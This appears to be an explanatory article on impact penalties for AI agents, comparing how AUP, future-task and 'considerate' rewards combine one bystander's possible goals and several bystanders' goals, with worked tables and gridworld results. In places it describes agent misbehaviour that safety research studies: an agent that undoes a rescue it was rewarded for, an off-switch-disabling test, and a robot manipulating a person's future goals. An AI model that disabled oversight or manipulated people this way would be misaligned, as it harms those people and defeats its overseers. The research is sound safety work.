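# Combining one bystander's possible goals and combining different bystanders in AI impact penalties

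## Impact penalties and the two kinds of list they combine

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward, based on how much the agent's action changes or damages what can still be achieved afterwards. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward usually describes only the designer's task, so a program that maximises it has no reason to avoid using up or breaking things outside that task.

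A robot earns one point for carrying a box across a living room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and nobody thought to mention vases in the reward, so the robot knocks it over rather than taking the time to go round. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain side effects, the unnecessary changes that an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal. A designer can add specific penalties for broken vases and scratched floors, but she can only list damage that she foresaw or has already seen. An impact penalty doesn't need to mention vases. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase, and the penalty can measure that loss of options without a definition of a vase.

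The acting agent is the AI system whose reward includes the penalty. A bystander is someone the agent affects but was not assigned to serve, such as the housemate who bought the vase.

### States, values and baselines

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states. A state is a complete snapshot: where the robot stands, where the box is, whether the vase is whole. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. A goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives points to states. A value function then gives, for one goal and one state, the number of points that someone can expect to collect from there on, with later points counting for less:

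V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₖ is the reward k steps after state s, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the window, and γ is 0.9. The goal's value is 0.81 two steps from the window, 0.35 ten steps away, and 0 if a locked door makes the window unreachable. The value depends on who is walking and how well they choose their steps; the *optimal* value function assumes the best possible choices. A goal's attainable value is how well it can be achieved from a given state.

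A penalty also needs a baseline, and the loss for a goal is the fall in its attainable value relative to that baseline. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes problems with two baselines. If the baseline is the state in which the robot began, the robot is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the course of events in which the robot never acted, the robot can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as impact for as long as it stays intact, and the robot does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Both problems appeared when the paper tested these baselines. The agent with the starting-state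 baseline interfered to stop a moving pallet, and the agent with the never-acted baseline returned the vase to the belt. The paper settles on a stepwise baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing at the present moment and starts afresh at every step.

Krakovna and colleagues disagree. In their counterexample, the robot opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. The stepwise comparison penalizes the robot for the coming breakage when it opens the door. One step later, doing nothing already leads to a broken vase, so shutting the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the beginning. The robot ought to undo its own effect when the effect is a draught but not when it is a rescue, and it is hard to see how a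 choice of baseline alone could distinguish the two cases.

The baseline need not be a good outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for grading the agent's performance. If the housemate was about to drop the vase, it still breaks when the robot does nothing, but the robot didn't cause the break.

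### Attainable utility preservation

The impact penalty that later work on this topic cites most often is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019. They describe reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designer writes a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designer notices mistakes and writes a better one. The designer can tolerate most mistakes, but not those that make the correct goal unattainable before the designer has found out what it is.

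Since nobody can write the correct goal down in advance, the designer supplies a stand-in: a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ. The agent learns how well it could do at each of them, and pays for any action that shifts those abilities. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the resulting reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

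R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable value of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is the average absolute change in attainable value across the auxiliary goals, multiplied by a strength parameter λ, so it penalizes a rise in ability as much as a fall.

We can apply the formula to the living room using invented numbers. The choice of path counts as a single action, and the robot has three auxiliary goals.

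| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Reach the kitchen | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reach the window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average absolute change | | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Suppose the short path, which goes through the vase, earns 0.1 more task reward because the robot arrives sooner. With λ at 1, the penalty for this path is 0.23 higher than for the path around the vase, so the robot goes around. With λ at 0.2, the difference in penalty shrinks to about 0.05, so the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase.

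The 2019 version adds up the changes instead of averaging them, then divides by a scale, such as the total of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). In the table that total is 2.0, so the path through the vase scores 0.9/2.0, or 0.45. Dividing keeps the penalty the same if the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by ten, but it does not balance the goals against one another. If the designer multiplies only the kitchen goal by a hundred, it far outweighs the vase goal in both the sum and the scale. This could not cause much trouble in the 2019 experiments, because every auxiliary reward lay between 0 and 1.

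Those experiments used gridworlds, toy environments of a few dozen squares in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each of the five levels tested for one kind of misbehaviour, such as pushing a crate into a corner from which it can't be retrieved, bumping into a pacing human or disabling an off-switch. Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so none of the goals was specifically about crates or humans. AUP with a model that looked several steps ahead still got the best outcome on all five levels. A simpler version without the model failed only on the off-switch. The default was thirty random goals, but Turner and his co-authors report that "merely *five* sufficed". They take this as a sign that value functions rise and fall together across goals, since a crate stuck in a corner, for example, gets in the way of almost any goal.

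The 2020 paper tested AUP in SafeLife, a video game that runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal, which came from a small neural network that had learned to compress screenshots from random play into one number. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent trained in the same way but without a penalty. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, AUP earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On an easier building task, side effects fell to 28%. On a more crowded version of that task, they fell only to 63%, and AUP earned less reward. On a demolition task, AUP cut side effects by only a quarter. A crude penalty on every changed cell cut them much more, though it earned less reward. Results were worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised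 the experimenters.

These results are less useful than they seem for choosing a rule to combine goals. If one random goal can stand in for all the others, then an average, a maximum and a single draw from the list will rank most actions in the same order, so success under one rule is weak evidence against the others. The choice of rule matters when the goals in the list produce different rankings.

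### Whose abilities AUP measures

Every Qᵢ in the formula is a forecast of how well *the robot* could do with its own arms and battery. The hope, as Turner (2022) states in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that retains its ability to optimise random goals also retains its ability to optimise the correct one. The robot's own abilities are the right thing to measure for that purpose, because the designer will give the corrected goal to the same robot.

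Changes in the robot's auxiliary values are a poor measure of what happens to the housemate. Suppose the robot, which has a long arm, moves the vase to a shelf near the ceiling. It can fetch the vase back at any time, so its auxiliary values hardly change and the penalty is close to zero, but the housemate can't reach the shelf. If the robot instead runs its battery flat in an empty room, nearly all its auxiliary values collapse and the penalty is large, although no bystander has lost anything. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) says that AUP and its relatives measure what an action forecloses "from the agent's perspective". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes both AUP and the future-task method of Krakovna and her co-authors as protecting the agent's own options. In the SafeLife paper, the inventors of AUP write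 that they neither assume nor model another agent.

Reading the auxiliary goals as things that a *bystander* might want therefore takes a further step. The sum and the λ can stay as they are, but each Qᵢ must now be a forecast of how well this particular person could do, given her reach, skills and habits. The designer needs a model of the person to make that forecast, and random numbers assigned to states no longer obviously represent her wishes.

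AUP is still in use in its original sense. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper of January 2026, builds it into a corrigible agent, one meant to let people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. As in 2020, the impact objective averages absolute changes across auxiliary functions, with a stepwise do-nothing baseline. Unlike the 2020 version, it compares expectations under the agent's beliefs, because the agent may not know which state it is in. Nayebi's sample auxiliaries include whether anything could still switch the agent off and whether its own set of values is unchanged. These are chosen by hand and describe the machine rather than any person's goals. Heitzig and Potham instead use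 AUP as one ingredient in a measure of what *humans* can attain.

### The future-task penalty

AUP averages over auxiliary goals without saying what the average is an average *of*. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues fills that gap. Side effects matter, on their account, because the same agent may have to do something else afterwards in the same house, so they treat the present task as the first of two and leave the next one unknown. The agent earns an auxiliary reward for being well placed to do it:

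r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. In the paper, each task is to reach a particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the attainable value of task i, which is γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs (averaged if outcomes are random). D(s) equals 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the method treats 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at any given step. β sets the weight of future tasks, and the experiments used the highest value that still let the agent finish its current task. The term is strictly a bonus, but it acts as a penalty because an agent that breaks the vase loses the part of the bonus that comes from vase tasks.

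By itself, the bonus can make the agent interfere with other people. Suppose a dish in a sushi restaurant is travelling along a belt towards a diner who will eat it. Many possible future tasks involve the dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and her co-authors prevent this with a baseline, the state s′ that the agent would be in if it had followed the default policy all along. In deterministic worlds, they credit each task with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′). The diner eats the sushi under the default policy, so tasks that need the sushi have a value of zero in s′, and the agent gets no bonus for keeping it from the diner.

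In the gridworld experiments, the exact version with a baseline left the sushi alone and caused no side effects on the levels where it could be run. Without the baseline, it took the sushi every time. The common alternative at the time, a reward for keeping the starting state reachable, saved the vase but failed wherever the task required an irreversible action, because losing that reward left the agent with no reason to avoid other side effects. A neural-network approximation broke about 0.12 vases per episode, compared with zero for the exact version and one for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

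The weights F(i) are the probabilities of the goals on the list. Only one of these goals is the bystander's real goal, so the weighted sum is an expected value. The robot still has to account for every goal, because it doesn't know which one is real.

### Other people's value functions

Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman proposed an agent that takes account of another agent in its environment by assuming that the other agent has the same kinds of reward. They thought this would complement penalties on overall impact. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues objected in *Be Considerate* (2021) that earlier penalties track only the acting agent's "own future abilities",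 and instead used a distribution over other agents' value functions. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues extended this concern for other agents to symbolic planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), where they define negative side effects by how a plan affects the agency of the other agents present.

Moving from one agent's goals to different people introduces conflict. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds to increase one user's influence over what happens next, and measured the effect on a bystander's influence. The bystander's influence fell in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. Influence in this sense is not the same as attainable value, so the figures don't transfer directly to a penalty. But the rule for combining people's interests does matter when one person's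 prospects improve while another's get worse, as happened in these gridworlds. In the AUP experiments, one agent's goals seemed to rise and fall together, so the rule for combining them had little chance to matter.

Economists and philosophers have long studied rules for turning a list of people's prospects into one number. Three of them come up again and again:

- The **sum rule** adds the entries. For a list of fixed length, averaging ranks actions in the same order.
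- The **worst-case rule** looks only at the largest loss. Across people it goes by the name of maximin, or "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls.
- The **Nash product**, after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the attainable values that remain, so that one person's near-zero drags the whole result down.

The Nash product has to multiply what the bystanders have left rather than their losses. If it multiplied losses, a single unaffected bystander, with a loss of 0, would make the product 0, removing the penalty for harm to everyone else.

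Suppose the robot can choose among three plans, and two housemates, Ana and Ben, would each have an attainable value of 1 if it did nothing. Because these starting values are equal, whoever ends up with the smallest value has the largest loss.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Smallest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | **1.20** | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | **0.50** | 0.250 |
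| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.45 | **0.315** |

Each rule picks a different plan. The same table can also describe a house without Ben if the columns are relabeled. The first figure is then how well Ana can do if she turns out to want the vase for flowers, and the second is how well she can do if she wants to sell it. The numbers stay the same, so each rule picks the same plan as before. But under plan A, Ben was certain to end up with 0.30, whereas Ana now only risks ending up with it.

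A designer who wants to respect several bystanders whose goals are uncertain needs a within-person rule to combine each bystander's possible goals and an across-person rule to combine the bystanders. The two tasks look formally the same, which raises the question of whether the same rule should do both.

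## Deciding what each entry in the list stands for

A designer who wants one rule for combining a person's possible goals and another for combining different people has to know which entries in the list belong to whom. Alamdari and colleagues designed the reward in the 2022 conference version of *Be Considerate* to work without that information. In their example, several students share a kitchen. The robot cooks alone, and then someone with fixed habits comes in, so the robot can help or hurt her only through the state in which it leaves the kitchen.

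### The considerate reward

The robot collects the reward for its own task, r₁, at every step. On the last step it also receives an amount that depends on s′, the state it leaves behind:

Before the last step: r_value = α₁ · r₁

On the last step: r_value = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(𝒱, P, s′)

𝒱 is a finite list of value functions, P gives each one a probability, and the aggregation function F turns the list into a single number. The coefficients α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the robot's own reward and other people's prospects count. If α₂ is 0, the robot ignores everyone else. In the future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues assumed that whoever acts next makes the best possible choices. The considerate reward doesn't need that assumption, so V(s′) can reflect what the next cook will achieve given her actual habits.

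The paper gives three versions of F:

| Version | F(𝒱, P, s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst-case | the smallest V(s′) among entries with P(V) above 0 |
| Losses-only | Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ) |

In the losses-only version, s₀ is the state in which the robot began, and the robot gets no credit for leaving anyone better off than they were in that state. The worst-case version uses the probabilities only to exclude impossible entries, so an entry with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as a nearly certain one. It also uses the lowest value among the possible entries, which may not belong to the entry with the largest loss. If Ana falls from 10 to 5 while Ben stays at 3, Ben is the worst case, even though the robot took nothing from him.

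Adding this amount to the robot's reward only at the end opens a loophole. If the next cook loses a point at every step, her value function is negative, and the robot can put off the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a robot with the expected version will still finish if it also loses points at each of its own steps, later points count in full, and it has some way of finishing, because never finishing would then lose it infinitely many points. They list the loophole among their method's limitations because other rewards don't meet those conditions.

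The paper leaves open what each entry in the list stands for. Each value function could belong to a different agent, or the whole list could hold the possible value functions of a single agent, "or anything in between". An entry could even be a blend of several agents' value functions. This is convenient because the designer doesn't have to know how many people will use the kitchen. It also means that the same formula applies whether P is a degree of belief or a share of the population.

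### Recording whose entry it is

A second formula in the paper restores the missing information. It numbers the agents i = 1, 2, … and gives each of them a separate list of possible value functions, numbered j. On the last step the reward becomes

r′_value = α₁ · r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾(s′)

P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that value function j is agent i's real one, and αᵢ is a caring coefficient for that agent alone. The inner sum is the within-person rule, and the outer sum is the across-person rule. Agent 1 is the robot. If every other agent's coefficient is 0, the formula reduces to the simplest future-task bonus, so Krakovna and her co-authors' method is the case in which every entry in the list belongs to one agent.

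The probabilities must now add up to 1 for each person rather than for the whole list. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to every entry in a pooled list and then thinks of a third thing that Ana might want. Adding that entry reduces Ben's weight. In the indexed version, it reduces only the weight on Ana's other possible goals, and Ben's coefficient doesn't change.

Apart from the weights, the index makes little difference as long as both rules are sums, because the designer can multiply the two sets of weights together and go back to a single list. It matters once the rules differ. The 2021 preprint of Alamdari and colleagues writes out such a case, in which the robot receives the smallest of the agents' *expected* values:

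γ · minᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾(s′)

This rule averages over each person's possible goals, then takes the worst case across people. The 2022 paper includes the idea only as a one-sentence suggestion and no longer includes the formula.

Suppose a list has two equally weighted entries, each with a value of 10 if the robot does nothing. Plan A leaves them at 10 and 2, so the losses are 0 and 8. Plan B leaves both at 5, so each loss is 5.

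| How the designer scores the losses | Plan A (0, 8) | Plan B (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the list | 4 | 5 | A |
| Worst case in the list | 8 | 5 | B |
| Mean within a person, worst case across people; both entries are Ana's | 4 | 5 | A |
| Mean within a person, worst case across people; one entry is Ana's, the other Ben's | 8 | 5 | B |

The mean picks Plan A and the worst case picks Plan B, whatever the entries stand for. The two-step rule picks Plan A if the entries are two things Ana might want, and Plan B if they belong to two people. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a robot that has only the numbers can't apply the rule.

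The formula in the preprint is flawed because it puts the caring coefficients inside the minimum, where they work as intended only when values are negative. Suppose Ana's expected value is −4 and Ben's is −5. Doubling Ana's coefficient turns her −4 into −8, so she becomes the worst-off person and the robot attends to her. If the values are 4 and 5 instead, Ana starts as the worst-off person, but doubling her coefficient turns her 4 into 8, so the robot attends to Ben.

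In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, the same group (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restated the method for pluralistic alignment, the project of making an AI system respect many people's differing values. They justify the list of value functions by both the diversity of people's goals and the robot's uncertainty about what is good for them, so a single probability distribution still has to represent both. The paper adds no experiments, but it extends the indexed version in two ways. The index i can now refer to a subgroup as well as an individual, and the robot can use a generalized Gini rule, which gives larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns and so falls between a plain sum and a worst-case rule.

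Subgroups bring back the problem that the index was meant to solve. The restatement defines P(Vᵢⱼ) as the probability that a value function is subgroup i's real one, but ten people who disagree don't have a single real value function. If a designer fills the subgroup's list with its ten members' value functions, the inner sum averages them as if they were guesses about one person's values. The restatement suggests that a voting method could first combine the members' value functions into a collective one. That would give the subgroup a value function to be uncertain about, but it would require a third rule, for combining people within a subgroup.

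### The experiments

The kitchen experiments used the expected version, with both caring coefficients at 1 and one point deducted for every action. Alamdari and colleagues compared three robots. The first had no added reward. The second followed the future-task method without its baseline, and valued the kitchen as if the robot itself were coming back to cook the next person's meal. The third, the considerate robot, used the next cook's own value function. The table gives the extra steps the robot took, followed by the extra steps the next cook needed.

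| Robot | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Values its own return | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Values the next cook | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the extra step is closing the fridge before the remaining food spoils. In Peanut, the robot's cooking contaminates the kitchen. The robot itself would need only one step of cleaning, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. Only the robot that models her allergy disinfects it, and after either of the other robots, she can't cook at all. In Salt, a tall robot that expects to return puts the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook needs one more step. In Cookies, both of the modified robots preheat the oven, which saves the next cook two steps.

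These results are good evidence for modelling the bystander's own abilities. They can't help with choosing F, because the robot knew who was coming and what she wanted to cook, so every list had a single entry.

A later experiment gives the robot's goals and the other person's situation separate terms in the reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. One term penalizes the agent for side effects, averaged over goals that it imagines for itself. The other rewards it for helping a trapped person, whose situation it estimates by putting itself in her place. In the basic level, the vat with the person inside stood on the shortest route to the agent's target. An agent with neither term smashed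 the vat to get past, accidentally rescuing her in 98.7% of episodes. Adding only the side-effect term cut rescues to 0.3%, because averaging over the agent's own goals protected the vat and left the person trapped in it. With both terms, the rate was 99.8%. Whose goals are averaged is not the only cause of these differences, because a rescue makes someone better off than inaction would, and a penalty alone never rewards that.

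The caring coefficients are easiest to understand from an experiment in the 2021 preprint. Two agents work at the same time in a small world modelled on Minecraft, where each has to make a box in a factory, and the factory has only one key. Alamdari and colleagues varied the caring coefficient of the first agent:

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
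| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

At the lowest coefficient, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it would lose the first agent 1 point and save the other agent 90, so the first agent starts to return it once the coefficient passes 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the other agent use the key first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so the first agent starts to do that at a coefficient of 1. The coefficient sets how many of its own points the agent will give up to save someone else one point. The 2022 paper tested a version in which the agents take turns. In that version, a high coefficient made the first agent carry extra materials for the second, and their average reward fell.

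Only the doll experiment compares the three versions of F on the same list. Six agents enter a room one at a time, each from a different entry point. Each wants to play with a doll and then leave the way it came. The list holds one value function per agent, with equal probabilities, and α₂ is 10. The robot is one of the six agents and decides where to leave the doll.

With the expected version, the robot leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. With the worst-case version, it puts the doll where it minimizes the distance to the farthest agent. With the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would be worse for agent 6. A robot that considers only its own return puts the doll by its own entrance, and a robot with no added reward takes the doll away. In their 2021 workshop paper *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alamdari,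 Klassen and colleagues found the same placements with α₂ at 5, so the result doesn't depend on the exact coefficient.

The calculation would be the same if a single child were about to come in through one of six doors and the robot didn't know which. That child might face the long walk from the far door, whereas one of the six agents certainly does.

The garden experiment used the indexed formula. Three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses a point per step. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, and she loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The robot's coefficients for itself and the third agent are both 1. When its coefficient for the gardener is 0, the robot walks through the garden. At 1, it goes around. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also keeps the third agent out and forces him to take the longer path. One trampling counts as 200 points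 at a coefficient of 10, well over the 50 points for the fence plus a few extra steps, but only 20 points at a coefficient of 1. The fence benefits the gardener at the third agent's expense, and an across-person rule has to settle this kind of conflict. But the robot knew what each agent wanted, so the inner sum over possible goals had only one term.

The mail-room experiment used *options* instead of value functions. In reinforcement learning, options are ready-made skills that an agent can start only from certain states. Five agents, A to E, may later want to collect a package, which requires a key. The robot can leave the key in one of three places. Its reward is α₂ times the probability that whoever comes next can reach the key, minus one point for each step the robot takes.

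| α₂ | Where the robot leaves the key | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest | C and D (40%) |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D (80%) |
| 25 | The common area, far away | All five (100%) |

With α₂ at 5, moving the key from Room 2 to the common area would add a fifth of 5, or 1 point, which is less than the robot would lose by making the walk. With α₂ at 25, it would add 5 points, so the robot moves the key. The probabilities are equal because the robot has no information about which of the five will come for a package.

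No experiment in the 2022 paper involved several people who each had several possible goals. Alamdari and colleagues explain that they kept the distributions simple to make the results easier to follow, so the robot was either certain of the future value function or considered a handful of possibilities. They also did not test the worst case across people's expected values. The two-step rule that separates Plan A from Plan B was therefore proposed but not tested experimentally.

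### What an entry can mean

An entry has at least five possible readings, which differ in what its weight measures and in how many of the listed losses will actually happen.

| The entry is | Its weight is | The losses that happen |
|---|---|---|
| A guess about what Ana wants | The chance that the guess is right | One of them |
| A goal that Ana may adopt later | The chance that she adopts it, or how long she keeps it | Perhaps all of them, one after another |
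| A goal that Ana holds alongside others | Its importance to her | All of them, to Ana |
| A different person | How much the designer cares about that person | All of them, to different people |
| A person who may or may not turn up | The chance that the person comes | Those of whoever comes |

**A guess about one person.** Assistance games are the standard model of this case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting. The human knows her objective, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over what it might be and updates it using each of her actions as evidence. If both entries in the Plan A example are guesses about Ana's objective, she has an equal chance of losing 8 or losing nothing under Plan A, and she is certain to lose 5 under Plan B.

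Since the robot can learn which guess is right, a designer can tell guesses about one person from entries for different people by asking what evidence would remove an entry from the list. *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025) separates uncertainty about an individual, which shrinks as the system deals with the same user repeatedly, from uncertainty about the population, which shrinks as it meets more users. If watching Ana for another month would eliminate an entry, that entry is a guess about Ana. Ben's entry would stay on the list however closely the robot watched her.

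Each entry can stand for a different person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend the assistance game from one human to N humans, whose payoffs may differ widely, with a robot that maximises the sum. A single human whose objective the robot shares has no reason to mislead it, but one of N humans may do better by exaggerating. In their game, the humans first show the robot what they like by choosing among the available rewards. Faking a preference means accepting a worse reward during that stage, and Fickinger and his co-authors examine how far this discourages faking. A designer who asks people directly how much they would lose from each plan should expect a worse version of the problem, because people give up nothing by answering falsely.

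**A goal for later.** Ana may want the vase for flowers this year and want to sell it next year. She can then suffer both losses, but at different times. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, discuss an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, it counts how often each friend has had her preferred kind of food so far, and the final score is the Nash product of these counts across all friends and dates. They describe this as treating the friends "as though each temporal version of each stakeholder were another individual". In a footnote, they mention that one could instead combine across dates for each friend and then across friends, or do the reverse.

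The two-step rule picks Plan B if this year's Ana and next year's Ana count as two individuals. If they count as one person, her loss of 0 this year partly offsets her loss of 8 next year, and the rule picks Plan A. Combining her losses across the two years seems right if she would accept that trade herself, as people do when they save for a holiday. It is less convincing if her later goals have replaced the earlier ones, because next year's Ana may not care that she could once have put flowers in the vase.

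Including goals that Ana might adopt later also creates a risk of manipulation. Klassen and his co-authors note that an AI system's actions can change what people want, and that a group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. If an entry's weight is the chance that Ana will adopt that goal, the robot could raise its score by steering her towards goals it has already protected. It can't do this if the weight is the chance that she has the goal today, because its later actions can't change whether she does.

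**Goals side by side.** Ana may want flowers in the vase and a clear floor at the same time. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep such goals as separate numbers and propose combining them in two stages. A personal utility function first turns each person's numbers into one, based on their priorities, and a system-level function then combines the results across people. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a weighted sum may not capture what someone wants, so the personal function is often non-linear. If Ana needs both the flowers and the floor for a dinner, a loss of 8 on either ruins the evening, and she would choose Plan B. The within-person rule then follows from her priorities and has little to do with anyone's uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power also accounts for many possible goals and many people. At the time of their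 paper, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined several values for each of several people.

In the mail-room experiment, an entry stands for a person who may not come, and its weight is a probability. When the robot leaves the key in Room 2, E can't reach it. If exactly one of the five people will want a package, the robot's 80% is the chance that this person gets one, and E has a one-in-five risk of being the person who doesn't. If all five will want packages, the 80% is the share of people who get one, and E is certain to go without. The robot leaves the key in the same place in both cases. Under this reading, to complete the two-step rule for Plans A and B, the designer must decide whether to average over who turns up before or after comparing people.

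The 2022 planning paper by Klassen and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse these readings. Each entry in its list pairs a goal with an agent, and a plan's score is the total weight of the pairs that the plan makes unachievable. Klassen and colleagues give two interpretations of a weight. It can be the probability that this agent, with this goal, acts next, or it can be the importance of keeping the goal available to the agent, even if nobody expects the agent to choose it.

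In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. Every pair has a weight of 1. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. If it stops to clean some of the squares, it blocks only the beaver's way to the wood and scores 1.

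Two of the three pairs belong to the beaver. Another plan that kept both the tree and the wood within reach but shut out the raccoon would also score 1. If exactly one animal acts next and the three pairs are equally likely, the tie is correct, since each plan has one chance in three of frustrating whoever acts. If both animals will act, the tie is hard to defend, because one plan leaves the beaver with one of its two alternatives while the other leaves the raccoon with nothing. The plans tie only because the designer could think of more possible goals for the beaver than for the raccoon.

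### Where the list comes from

The way a designer obtains the value functions often determines what they stand for. Alamdari and colleagues do not try to obtain a realistic distribution over other agents' value functions in their workshop paper, but their 2021 preprint mentions some possible sources, including watching the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing. Watching one housemate for a month yields guesses about her. Crowdsourcing yields a sample of different people, and a designer who uses the sample to model Ana is treating other people's wishes as guesses about hers. That can be reasonable if the robot knows nothing about her yet, but not when the people who supplied the answers are also the people in the house.

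Much of the data on human preferences doesn't show whose preferences they are. Developers of language models commonly train a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), current practice doesn't distinguish between users, so the model learns their average opinion. A prediction of 0.6 could then mean that six people in ten always prefer the first response, or that everyone prefers it six times in ten. In the first case, choosing the first response always gives four people in ten the one they like less, and no rule applied later can find these people because the data doesn't identify them. Recording who gave each answer solves this problem. Vamplew and colleagues point to the PRISM dataset, which includes information about who provided each piece of feedback and how much they care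 about qualities such as factuality and safety. This is enough to build a personal utility function for each provider before combining them.

A designer can also do without a list of goals. Yang and colleagues note that an assistant often doesn't know what bystanders want. They measure a bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much information her actions carry about the state of the world some steps later. If every door opens no matter which button she presses, her actions carry no information about what happens next, and her empowerment is zero. This gives one number per person without anyone having to guess her goals. However, Alamdari and colleagues point out that the measure can respond to features of the world that people have no interest in controlling. For example, a housemate who can switch forty useless lamps on and off may score higher than one who can reach the kitchen.

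## Combining one bystander's possible goals

Suppose that only Ana is at home, and the robot needs the shelf where her vase stands. The robot assigns probability 0.95 to her wanting the vase for flowers (goal 1) and 0.05 to her wanting to sell it (goal 2). Under Plan G, the robot shoves the vase aside and scratches the glaze, which hardly matters for flowers but ruins the sale. Under Plan H, it packs the vase into a crate in the attic, which is a nuisance for either goal.

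| | Loss under goal 1 (flowers) | Loss under goal 2 (sale) | Expected loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan G | 1 | 10 | **1.45** | 10 |
| Plan H | 3 | 4 | 3.05 | **4** |

Averaging over Ana's possible goals favors Plan G, while using the worst case favors Plan H because of a goal she probably doesn't have. Both comparisons need a common scale, on which a loss of 10 on the sale is ten times as bad as a loss of 1 on the flowers.

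### The average and the worst case

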